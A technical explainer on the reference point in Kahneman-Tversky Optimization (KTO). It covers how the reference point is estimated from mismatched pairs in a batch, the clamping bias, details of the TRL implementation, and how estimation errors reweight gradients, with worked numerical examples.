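# The reference point in KTO and related preference training methods, and what happens when it is estimated badly

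## What a reference point does in training from human feedback

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. It is a form of preference training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and, in most cases, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as an alternative to methods that need people to compare two answers side by side. For each answer in the training data, KTO computes how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability, then subtracts a baseline called the reference point. An answer above the reference point counts as a gain and one below it as a loss, and the distance from the reference point affects how strongly the next update changes that answer's probability.

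### Pairs and labels

In paired data, each record holds a prompt x and two answers, and an annotator has preferred one answer, y_w, to the other, y_l. For example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two candidate replies, with a label showing which one a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used this dataset when it introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which KTO is usually compared with.

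Binary feedback carries less information than paired feedback. Each record holds a prompt, one answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. These labels are easy to collect. A thumbs-up button produces them, and so could an automatic toxicity detector or a note that a support ticket was closed. One can also convert paired data into binary data by labelling every y_w desirable and every y_l undesirable, which turns n pairs into 2n labelled answers. This conversion loses information, since the less bad of two bad answers is labelled desirable.

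Training on single answers instead of pairs can still work well. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset and kept only one answer per prompt for KTO, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 judged the KTO model's answers better than the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The 90% confidence intervals, nearly four points either side, overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO did no worse than DPO than that it did better.

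### The policy, the reference model and the log-ratio

Training starts from two copies of one model. The policy, written π_θ, is the copy whose parameters θ the training changes. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen copy that stays behind as an anchor. Either copy assigns a probability π(y|x) to an answer y given a prompt x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. The log-ratio compares the two copies on a given answer:

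r(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The logarithm is natural, so r is measured in nats. At the start of training, r is zero for every answer. A value of 0.69 means that the answer has become twice as probable, and a negative value means that it has become less probable. Because r is a sum over tokens, small changes in each token's probability can produce a large r for a long answer. If each of 300 tokens becomes 4% more probable, r is about 12 nats, and the whole answer is more than a hundred thousand times as probable as before.

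The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between policy and reference model is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model writes each half the time, and the policy writes A 80% of the time. The log-ratio of A is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and that of B is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or 0.19 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The answers have to be sampled from the policy, because the same two log-ratios average −0.22 over the reference model's answers, half of which are A and half B.

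### The RLHF objective and its normalising constant

DPO and KTO both descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to paired data, so that every answer gets a score R(x,y). The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Then they train the policy to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

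(average of R(x,y) over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring replies.

This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

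π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the normalising constant or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. In the two-answer example, suppose β is 0.1 and the rewards are 0.139 for A and 0 for B. The scaling factors are then about 4 and 1, so Z(x) is about 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the optimal policy writes A about 80% of the time. For a real prompt, the sum runs over every text the model could produce, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

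Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the identity behind DPO, with r now the log-ratio of the optimal policy:

R(x,y) = β · r(x,y) + β · log Z(x)

So multiplying the log-ratio by β and adding a constant that depends only on the prompt gives the reward. In the example the constant is 0.092, so answer A gets 0.047 + 0.092 = 0.139 and answer B gets −0.092 + 0.092 = 0, which are the original rewards.

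Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant, because it appears in both. A single labelled answer has no second reward to subtract, so the constant remains unknown. We can compute the answer's log-ratio, but the data don't determine how high it must be for the answer to count as well rewarded. Training on binary labels therefore needs another way to set that threshold.

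### The two losses in one notation

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one preferred pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)])

and training lowers it by raising the log-ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. For one labelled answer, the KTO loss is

λ_D · (1 − σ(β · [r(x,y) − z0])) if the answer is desirable,

λ_U · (1 − σ(β · [z0 − r(x,y)])) if it is undesirable.

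In KTO, the reference point z0 takes the place that the rejected answer's log-ratio has in DPO. It is defined as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, averaged over prompts, so an answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the average for the policy's own output. The training code uses a rough estimate from the current batch. The aim is for desirable answers to end up with log-ratios above z0 and undesirable ones below it (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025, *Humanline*).

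The sigmoid turns an answer's distance from the reference point, z0, into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z0. The curve is steepest there and flattens on both sides (saturation), so an answer far from z0 barely affects the next update. β determines how far that is. At β = 0.1, a distance of 10 nats moves the sigmoid's input by one. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 0.1 was close to the best setting on most of their datasets.

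The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, n_D and n_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 4/3. If there is one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 13.3.

In RLHF, the KL divergence is a penalty whose gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In KTO, the KL term z0 is detached, which means the code treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so it only shifts the point from which the loss measures each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many recent recipes for training models to reason drop the KL penalty entirely, but that doesn't settle what a loss like KTO's should subtract.

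Papers differ in where they put β, which can confuse readers who move between them. Rafailov and colleagues write the implicit reward as β times the log-ratio. One version of the KTO paper includes β in both the reward and the reference point, as does *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) defines both without β, as in the formulas above. The losses are the same, but when β is 0.1, a reference point of 2 in the convention without β is 0.2 in the convention with it.

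The terms are also easy to confuse. The reference model is a neural network, while the reference point is a number. Liu and colleagues use "baseline" for a fixed model, often the initial one, whereas most of the literature uses it for a quantity subtracted from a reward.

### Two older ideas behind the subtraction

That second meaning of "baseline" comes from policy-gradient learning, the branch of reinforcement learning in which a model samples answers, receives rewards and raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. Suppose three answers to one prompt earn 7, 8 and 9. These rewards push all three answers up, and only small differences between large pushes indicate that the last is better than the first. Subtracting a typical reward of 8 changes the pushes to −1, 0 and +1. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains that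 subtracting a baseline b leaves the expected gradient unchanged if b is independent of the answer given the prompt, because the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. A common choice is the leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models.

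In that setting, a badly chosen baseline makes the gradient estimate less precise but does not bias it. Han and Hu show that this guarantee fails when the sampling model differs from the trained one and the code clips or truncates the correction for the difference. KTO is even further from meeting the guarantee's conditions, because its answers come from a fixed dataset and its baseline is inside a sigmoid, where subtracting a constant changes the slope as well as the value. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO's parameterisation needs no baseline. In ordinary RLHF, they note, the term β · log Z(x) acts as one, and leaving it out does not move the optimum but can make the gradient very noisy.

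KTO takes the term "reference point", and the idea of applying a curve to the difference, from psychology. In prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they own now, rather than final wealth, as in classical theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave an outcome at distance d from the reference point the value d^α if it is a gain and −λ · d^α if it is a loss. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, fitted the curve to each student's choices, and found a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. An exponent below 1 means diminishing sensitivity, so a gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a gain of $200 only 106. The factor λ expresses loss aversion, and it gives a loss of $100 a value of −129. The students' choices between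 mixed gambles are consistent with loss aversion, since the median student wanted a possible win of $202 to offset an even chance of losing $100.

KTO keeps the general shape of this curve but measures gains and losses in nats instead of dollars. It replaces the power function, which is awkward to optimise, with a sigmoid, which also bends one way for gains and the other way for losses. Two weights, λ_D and λ_U, replace the single loss-aversion factor, and their recommended range favours gains, if either, whereas the students gave more weight to losses. Neither 0.88 nor 2.25 appears in KTO's loss function. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that people's sense of good and bad text almost certainly follows a different curve from their sense of money, so the psychology is better taken as the source of the design than as evidence that the design is right.

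### One answer, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, a desirable answer has a log-ratio of 12 nats, and the reference point is 2 nats. The answer is 10 nats above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73. With λ_D = 1, the loss is 0.27. If the same answer were labeled undesirable, its value would be σ(−1) = 0.27 and its loss 0.73, and training would push its probability down. Code that mistakenly applied β to the log-ratio but not to the reference point would compute σ(1.2 − 2) = 0.31 for the desirable answer, as if it were below the reference point.

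One pass of the answer through each model gives the 12, up to rounding. The 2 stands for an average over everything the policy might write, which no one can compute exactly, so the code uses an estimate. If the estimate were 10, the answer's value would fall from 0.73 to 0.55, although neither the answer nor either model had changed.

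## Computing the reference point from a batch, and where the estimate goes wrong

The trainer would have to sample new answers from the policy at every step to measure KTO's reference point directly. This is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, but can score a finished answer in a single pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore reuse the answers already in the batch, pairing each one with a prompt it does not belong to.

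### From a batch to one number

A microbatch is the group of examples that one device processes in one pass. For a microbatch of m prompts with their answers, the procedure is:

1. Shift the answers by one place, so that each prompt gets its neighbour's answer and the leftover answer wraps round to the other end of the list.
2. Score every mismatched pair under the policy and under the reference model, adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
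3. Subtract the second score from the first, which gives one log-ratio per pair.
4. Average the log-ratios.
5. If the average is negative, replace it with zero. This is called clamping.
6. Detach the result, ẑ0, and use it as the reference point for all m correctly matched examples.

Here is a microbatch of four with invented scores:

| Prompt | Answer joined to it | log π_θ | log π_ref | Log-ratio |
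|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | y4 | −412 | −415 | 3 |
| x2 | y1 | −288 | −281 | −7 |
| x3 | y2 | −350 | −358 | 8 |
| x4 | y3 | −197 | −199 | 2 |

The four log-ratios add up to 6, so ẑ0 is 1.5 nats. A desirable answer with a log-ratio of 12 on its own prompt then counts as a gain of 10.5. If the third log-ratio had been 0 instead of 8, the average would have been −0.5 and the clamp would have returned 0. KTO clamps the estimate because an average of a few log-ratios can easily fall below zero, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

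### Why the pairs are mismatched, and what they cost

The batch already contains log-ratios for the matched pairs, and averaging them would take almost no extra computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not use them because people often chose these answers as particularly good or bad examples for their prompts. Their log-ratios are therefore unusually large in one direction or the other, and poorly reflect the policy's typical output.

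The same paper defends the bias on psychological grounds. People judging a text don't know the full range of what a model could write either, so they rely on whatever comes to mind easily, such as outputs they rated recently, whether or not those would suit the prompt. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. The analogy makes a biased reference point seem less strange, but it gives no reason to expect the bias to have the right size, or even the right sign.

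The paper describes the extra computation as one additional forward pass, but both the policy and the reference model have to score the mismatched pairs, which makes two. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An ordinary step then takes the equivalent of four forward passes (one forward and one backward through the policy, and one forward through the reference model), and the mismatched pairs add two more. If the trainer scores all the pairs under the reference model once before training and stores the results, an ordinary step takes the equivalent of three and the mismatched pairs add one. The policy's scores can't be stored in the same way because the policy changes with every update.

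### The printed formula and the code

In the paper, the estimate reads

ẑ0 = max(0, (1/m) · Σ log[π_θ(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i)]), summed over 1 ≤ i < m, with j = (i + 1) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. Taken literally, this is wrong. With m = 4, i takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so the sum has three terms but the formula divides by four. The values of j are 2, 3 and 0, and there is no answer y_0 if the count starts at 1. Counting from zero, as programmers do, repairs everything: i runs from 0 to 3, j takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 0, and all four pairs appear. The lower limit is almost certainly a slip. Anyone who implements it as printed, leaving out one pair but still dividing by m, shrinks the average by a quarter when m is 4 and by half when m is 2.

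The 2025 trainer code in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, uses all m pairs and divides by m. It shifts the answers by moving the last one to the front, as in the table above. The paper shifts them the other way, which makes no difference. With either shift, no example keeps its own answer as long as m is at least 2. A comment in the code wrongly describes the step as reversing the order of the answers, which would leave the middle example of an odd-sized batch with its own answer.

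With m = 1, the shift leaves the answer paired with its own prompt. Whenever the answer's log-ratio is positive, ẑ0 equals that log-ratio, so the example sits at its own reference point. The TRL code raises an error if the batch size per device is 1.

TRL builds the mismatched pairs before training begins, in consecutive chunks the size of the batch on one device. It then reads the data in file order so that each batch matches a chunk. The trainer has since been rewritten, but Hugging Face's current documentation page, *KTO Trainer*, still requires this sequential order. Users should therefore shuffle the file beforehand, because the trainer won't. Each prompt is also paired with the same mismatched answer in every epoch (each full pass through the data).

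When training runs on several devices, the 2025 code adds a step to the paper's method. Each device averages its own pairs, then the code averages those results across devices before clamping. Eight devices with four examples each therefore share one ẑ0 computed from 32 pairs. In gradient accumulation, one device processes several microbatches before a single update, and each microbatch gets its own estimate. Eight microbatches of four examples produce eight estimates from four pairs each, even though the effective batch size is also 32. The documentation recommends at least four examples per step and warns that a large effective batch does not make up for a small per-step batch.

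### Older versions of the estimate

Several other estimators have circulated under the name KTO. Bakshi (2024), in *Paper Math*, quotes an early version of the KTO paper, which pairs prompts with "unrelated outputs" and marks these outputs with a subscript U. Bakshi found the notation confusing because the paper also used U for "undesirable", and he settled the question by reading TRL's first implementation. It computed the baseline for desirable answers from the undesirable answers in the batch, and the baseline for undesirable answers from the desirable ones, with each answer still paired with its own prompt.

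That version behaves quite differently from mismatching. Suppose training has brought the desirable answers to an average log-ratio of +10 and the undesirable ones to −10. The clamp raises the baseline for desirable answers from −10 to 0, so they lie 10 nats above it. The undesirable answers have a baseline of +10 and lie 20 nats below it. This imbalance grows as training separates the two groups further. The estimator also fails if a batch contains only one label.

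ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, an early introduction to the code library released with the KTO paper, uses the same opposite-label scheme in a simplified teaching example, and notes that the library's proper KTO trainer does not need both labels in every batch. A later introduction, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, has a new example in which each label supplies its own baseline. Desirable answers with an average log-ratio of +10 then get a baseline of +10, so on average they do not exceed it. The new example also does not detach the baseline. Its docstring warns that the code is a fake version of KTO.

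### Answers that the policy did not write

Even with the right code, the estimate averages over the wrong answers. The KL divergence requires answers sampled from the policy, and these come from a dataset. For answers from any source q, the average log-ratio on a prompt is

average of r under q = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ)

This follows from adding and subtracting the average of log q on the left-hand side. The left-hand side is positive only if the policy has moved closer to the source of the answers than the reference model was. If q is the policy, the second term is zero, which leaves the true KL divergence.

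Now let the answers come from the reference model, for the same prompts. The first term vanishes instead, and the average is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This can never be positive. For a direct proof, use the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t:

Σ π_ref · log(π_θ/π_ref) ≤ Σ π_ref · (π_θ/π_ref − 1) = Σ π_θ − Σ π_ref = 1 − 1 = 0

where the sums run over all answers y. (If the reference model gives some answers zero probability, the sum skips them and the bound still holds.) Equality requires the two models to agree completely. So however far the policy has moved, a large sample of the reference model's answers yields a negative average, which the clamp turns into zero.

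In the two-answer example from the previous section, where training raised A from 50% to 80%, the true KL divergence is 0.193 nats. The log-ratio averages −0.223 over the reference model's answers, so ẑ0 is clamped to zero.

The estimate also varies by chance when there are few answers. With four answers from the reference model, the average is positive if at least three are A, which happens in 5 batches out of 16. The clamped estimate averages about 0.06 over all batches, less than a third of the true value.

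Data from other sources can make the estimate too low or too high. In the same example, the average log-ratio reaches zero when about 66% of the answers in the dataset are A, and it matches the true value at 80%. If every answer is A, the average is 0.47, more than twice the true value.

The reference-model case can arise in practice. *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* explains how to sample answers from a trained model, label them and use them as feedback data for another round of training. If the new round starts from that same model, then that model is also the reference model, and all the answers in the data come from it. But KTO then pairs these answers with other prompts, and the proof only covers answers paired with the prompts they were generated from. The proof carries over exactly only if the reference model would answer all the prompts in the same way.

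### Prompts that do not fit

A mismatched pair might combine a tax question with a soup recipe, a response the policy would almost never give. Such pairs measure how training has changed the probability of these unlikely responses, and the result can be positive or negative.

Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B half the time each after either of two prompts. The policy learns to write A 80% of the time after the first prompt and B 80% of the time after the second, and the batch contains A for the first prompt and B for the second. Shifting the answers swaps them, so each prompt is paired with an answer whose probability has fallen from 50% to 20%. The average log-ratio is −0.92, and ẑ0 is clamped to zero. Now suppose instead that the policy writes A 80% of the time after both prompts and both answers in the batch are A. Each mismatched log-ratio is then 0.47, and so is ẑ0.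 The true KL divergence is 0.193 in both cases.

The estimate is therefore too low when the policy has learned to fit its answers to the prompt, and too high when it favours the same kind of answer everywhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point should limit the second kind of learning, because if a model raises the reward of a desirable example bluntly, the KL term also rises and the loss does not improve. In this small example, unlike the true KL divergence, the mismatched estimate distinguishes the two kinds of learning.

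TRL's shift always gives each prompt an answer from another row of the file, but that row may hold the same prompt. If a file lists the preferred answer to each prompt and then the rejected one, a microbatch of four contains two prompts twice each. After the shift, the second row has the first row's answer and the fourth row has the third's, so half the prompts are still paired with answers to them. These are all desirable answers, whose log-ratios training is meant to raise, so they bias the estimate upwards. Shuffling the file makes it rare for rows with the same prompt to be adjacent.

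Length limits cause a smaller distortion. The 2025 TRL code shortens the prompt if the prompt and answer together are too long, and cuts the answer if that isn't enough. An answer that fits after its own short prompt may lose its ending when it is paired with another example's long prompt, and the log-ratio then leaves out the missing tokens.

### Noise and the clamp

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp biases the estimate upward and note that it also reduces the variance. The size of the bias depends on how noisy the average is. Suppose the log-ratios of individual mismatched pairs have a standard deviation of 10 nats, which is plausible for answers of a few hundred tokens, though the true figure varies from run to run. If the pairs are independent, the average of m of them has a standard deviation of s = 10/√m.

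Suppose also that the average follows a bell curve centred on zero. Half the batches then give a negative average, which the clamp replaces with zero, and the other half keep their positive values. The mean after clamping is s/√(2π), or about 0.4 s. With four pairs s is 5, so the bias is 2.0 nats. With 32 pairs s is 1.8 and the bias is 0.7. For a bell curve centred on some other value μ, the mean after clamping is μ·Φ(μ/s) + s·φ(μ/s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. The table gives the result for three values of μ:

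| Pairs | Standard deviation of the average | Mean ẑ0 if μ = −5 | Mean ẑ0 if μ = 0 | Mean ẑ0 if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

TRL combines the averages from all devices before clamping, which reduces the bias. With eight devices and four pairs on each, the bias at μ = 0 is 0.7 nats. It would be 2.0 nats if each device clamped its own average first.

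Despite the bias, the clamp never makes a single estimate worse, because the true KL divergence is at least zero and raising a negative estimate to zero brings it closer. The positive bias is relative to the unclamped average, which may be far below the true value. Suppose the KL divergence is 5 nats but the log-ratios of the mismatched pairs average 0. With four pairs, the clamp raises the mean estimate to 2.0 nats, which is still 3 nats too low. With 32 pairs, the mean estimate is only 0.7 nats, and the root-mean-square error is slightly higher than with four pairs, at 4.4 nats instead of 4.2. A larger batch estimates the mean of the mismatched log-ratios more precisely, but this helps only if that mean is near the KL divergence.

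These figures assume independent pairs. The trainer reads examples in file order, so if the file is sorted by topic or source, each batch will contain similar examples whose log-ratios tend to be high or low together. The noise will then be larger than the table shows. The noise also affects every example in a step alike, so the errors can average out only across steps.

### One number for every prompt

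Every example in the microbatch gets the same ẑ0, however different the prompts are. Whether this is an error depends on how the reference point is defined. The early version that Bakshi quotes defines it as an average over prompts, on the assumption that people judge an answer against all the prompts and answers they have seen. Under that definition, the examples should share one value. The later version uses several prompts only to estimate the reference point, not to define it.

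The shared reference point can be far off as a baseline for comparing an answer with what the policy would write for the same prompt. Log-ratios are sums over tokens, so the KL divergence is usually larger for prompts that call for long answers. Suppose it is 0.2 nats for a prompt with a one-word answer and 20 nats for one that asks for an essay. Even a perfect estimate of the average, 10.1 nats, is 9.9 too high for the first prompt and 9.9 too low for the second. These errors cancel across prompts, but each prompt's error persists through training.

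Long answers also dominate the estimate. If each token's log-probability has risen by 0.02, a 600-token answer contributes 12 nats and a 20-token answer 0.4. One long and three short answers average 3.3, so a short desirable answer with a log-ratio of 0.4 falls 2.9 nats below the reference point and is treated as a loss. In a batch of four short answers, it would be exactly at the reference point. TRL's fixed chunks group each answer with the same examples in every epoch, so training for more epochs doesn't average out this effect.

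### When the estimate is zero or too low

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect ẑ0 to fall quickly towards zero when supervised fine-tuning on the desirable answers precedes KTO and the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model. Because the policy has already learned what is desirable, KTO mostly moves probability from the undesirable answers to many others, so the policy diverges very little from the reference model. They add that the estimate may also be too low, because the policy may learn to avoid undesirable answers after any prompt. Such answers then have negative log-ratios even in mismatched pairs, which lowers the average.

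In these cases, the KTO paper allows users to skip the estimate and set ẑ0 = 0. It describes estimation as necessary if there was no supervised fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning data were not part of the KTO data. TRL users can skip the estimate by choosing the apo_zero_unpaired loss, which in the 2025 code is the KTO loss with the reference point fixed at zero.

Setting ẑ0 to zero is better justified when the policy has barely moved, because the true value is then close to zero and skipping the estimate adds little error. If the justification is instead that the estimate is too low, setting ẑ0 to zero saves computation but leaves the error unchanged or makes it larger, because the true value is above the estimate.

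A user also can't tell these situations apart by looking at ẑ0. Fine-tuning on the desirable answers brings the reference model closer to their source, which makes KL(q ‖ π_ref) small for these answers on their own prompts. Their average log-ratio can't exceed that quantity, however far the policy moves. Mismatching the prompts loosens this limit but doesn't remove the problem, and TRL still logs the estimate as "kl". To check whether the policy has stayed close to the reference model, the user has to sample some answers from the policy and average their log-ratios, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

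## Working out what a wrong reference point does to the gradient

The estimate ẑ0 can be several nats too high or too low for any of the reasons in the previous section. We write the error as Δ, so that ẑ0 = z0 + Δ. Each training update moves the parameters θ against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An error in the reference point therefore affects training only by changing the gradient.

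### The gradient for one answer

The loss of a desirable answer is λ_D · (1 − σ(β · [r − z0])). Its gradient follows from the chain rule and three facts:

- The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(t) = σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)). It is always positive, peaks at 0.25 when t is 0, and has the same value at t and −t.
- The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the log-ratio is just ∇ log π_θ(y|x).
- The reference point is detached, so it adds no gradient of its own.

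The result is −λ_D · β · σ′(β · [r − z0]) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x). For an undesirable answer, r and z0 swap places inside the sigmoid. This flips the sign and leaves σ′ unchanged, so one formula covers both labels:

gradient = d · λ · β · σ′(β · [r(x,y) − z0]) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Here d is −1 for a desirable answer and +1 for an undesirable one, and λ is λ_D or λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix.

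The product λ · β · σ′ is the example weight. Since z0 appears only inside σ′, which is always positive, an error in z0 cannot reverse the direction of the push on a single answer. The loss function always pushes a desirable answer's probability up and an undesirable one's down. This holds even when a desirable answer falls below the reference point and so counts as a loss in prospect theory.

In the first section's example, a desirable answer had a log-ratio of 12 nats, β was 0.1 and the reference point was 2, which makes σ′ 0.197. If the reference point is estimated as 10 instead, the loss rises from 0.27 to 0.45, but σ′ only rises to 0.248. The answer's gradient is about a quarter larger and points in the same direction.

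The weight is a bell-shaped function of the log-ratio, centred on the reference point. With β = 0.1, it falls to half its peak about 18 nats from the centre and to a tenth at about 36 nats. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the update vanishes as the log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity. They point out that ignoring a desirable answer with a very negative log-ratio helps if the answer is mislabelled, but hurts if it is a hard example that the policy needs to learn from.

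A wrong reference point shifts the whole curve, which changes which answers have almost no effect on training. If a desirable answer has a log-ratio of −30, σ′ is 0.045 when the reference point is 0 and 0.018 when it is 10. Overestimating the reference point by 10 nats therefore removes more than half of this answer's influence, whether its label is right or wrong.

### A restatement that would break this result

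The result depends on the label determining which formula KTO uses. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) restates KTO so that the value is σ(r − z0) if r is at least z0 and σ(z0 − r) if r is below it, with β included in r. In this version, the label determines only whether λ_D or λ_U multiplies the loss.

Taken literally, this describes a different algorithm. Training would raise the probability of every answer whose log-ratio is above the reference point and lower the probability of every answer whose log-ratio is below it, whether people had labelled the answer desirable or undesirable. An error that moved the reference point from one side of an answer's log-ratio to the other would then reverse the direction of that answer's update. At the first step, when every log-ratio and the reference point are zero, training would raise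 the probability of all the undesirable answers.

The original paper, the formula in Hugging Face's documentation and published code all split the cases by label. The code computes one loss for the desirable answers and its mirror image for the undesirable ones. Jung and colleagues also use the label version in their analysis, where they set the reference point to zero and write KTO's objective for a pair as −σ(r) for the preferred answer and −σ(−r) for the rejected one. The other formula therefore looks like a slip. It may come from prospect theory, whose value function splits outcomes by whether they lie above or below the reference point.

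### How much a weight can change

The logarithm of σ′(t) has slope 1 − 2σ(t), which lies between −1 and 1. Moving t by some amount therefore changes log σ′ by less than that amount. An error Δ in the reference point moves t by β|Δ|, so it multiplies or divides an example's weight by at most e^(β|Δ|). For two answers, the error can raise one weight and lower the other, so the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of at most e^(2β|Δ|).

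Suppose β is 0.1 and a batch holds a desirable answer at +20 nats and an undesirable one at −20. With the reference point at 0, σ′ is 0.105 for both. With the reference point at 10, the desirable answer is 10 nats away and its σ′ is 0.197, while the undesirable answer is 30 nats away and its σ′ is 0.045. The ratio of the desirable answer's σ′ to the undesirable answer's rises from 1 to 4.4, compared with a limit of e^2, or 7.4.

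The bounds grow quickly with β. For an error of 5 nats they are:

| β | Largest factor for one weight | Largest factor for the ratio of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 148 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β from 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have already had supervised fine-tuning, and from 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct without further fine-tuning, they recommend 0.5. The effect of an error in the reference point depends on the product β|Δ|, so the second group is more exposed, and this is also the group for which they consider estimating the reference point necessary. However, a larger β tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model, so the log-ratios and the errors may be smaller too.

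The change in an answer's weight comes close to the bound only when the answer is far from the reference point. There σ′ shrinks almost exponentially with distance, so each nat of error changes the weight by a factor of nearly e^β. At β = 0.1, an error of 10 nats reduces the weight of an answer exactly at the reference point by only 21%. At the same β, a small error causes the largest absolute change in weight when the answer is about 13 nats from the reference point, where σ′ is steepest.

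If the error multiplies all the weights in a batch by the same factor, it acts like a change in the learning rate. This happens when all the answers are far out on the same side of the reference point. The AdamW optimizer, which Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, largely cancels a steady common factor because it divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. Without this cancellation, the error might do damage, since they found performance more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. AdamW does not cancel changes in the ratios between weights.

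Training tends to put desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Overestimating the reference point therefore moves it closer to the desirable answers and further from the undesirable ones, which has much the same effect as raising λ_D and lowering λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that even with the exact reference point, the loss saturates faster for undesirable answers because the reference point can't be negative.

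The recommended range for λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) ends at 4/3, or at 3/2 in one version of the KTO paper. For answers at +20 and −20 nats with β = 0.1, overestimating the reference point by 1.9 nats is enough to shift the ratio of their weights from 1 to 4/3. In the previous section's illustration with four mismatched pairs, the clamp alone added about 1.9 nats on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the recommended range by experiment, using the estimated reference point, so the range may already compensate for some of the usual bias.

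Errors that average out to zero have a milder effect. They lower the average weight of answers near the reference point and raise it for those far away, roughly as a smaller β would. At β = 0.1, an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 5 nats reduces the average weight of an answer at the reference point by about 6%. With gradient accumulation, each microbatch also has its own error, so two desirable answers with the same log-ratio can have different weights in one update.

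The bounds assume that λ depends only on the label. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, as future work, giving desirable answers a higher λ_D below the reference point than above it. The weight would then jump at the reference point. If the higher value were 2.25 times the lower one, like the loss-aversion factor in prospect theory, a tiny error in z0 could change the weight of an answer with a log-ratio close to z0 by that factor, though it still would not change the sign of the push.

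### How the gradient of a batch can reverse

Each update adds up the gradients of many answers with respect to the same parameters. When two answers push a parameter in opposite directions, their weights determine which way it moves.

Take the answers at +20 and −20 nats again, with λ = 1 for both, and consider a single parameter. Suppose that raising it by a small amount raises the log-probability of the desirable answer by that amount and the log-probability of the undesirable answer by twice as much. The desirable answer pushes the parameter up with strength σ′ × 1 and the undesirable one pushes it down with strength σ′ × 2. (The common factor β is left out.)

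| Reference point | σ′, desirable | σ′, undesirable | Net push on the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.070 | +0.009 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.045 | +0.106 |

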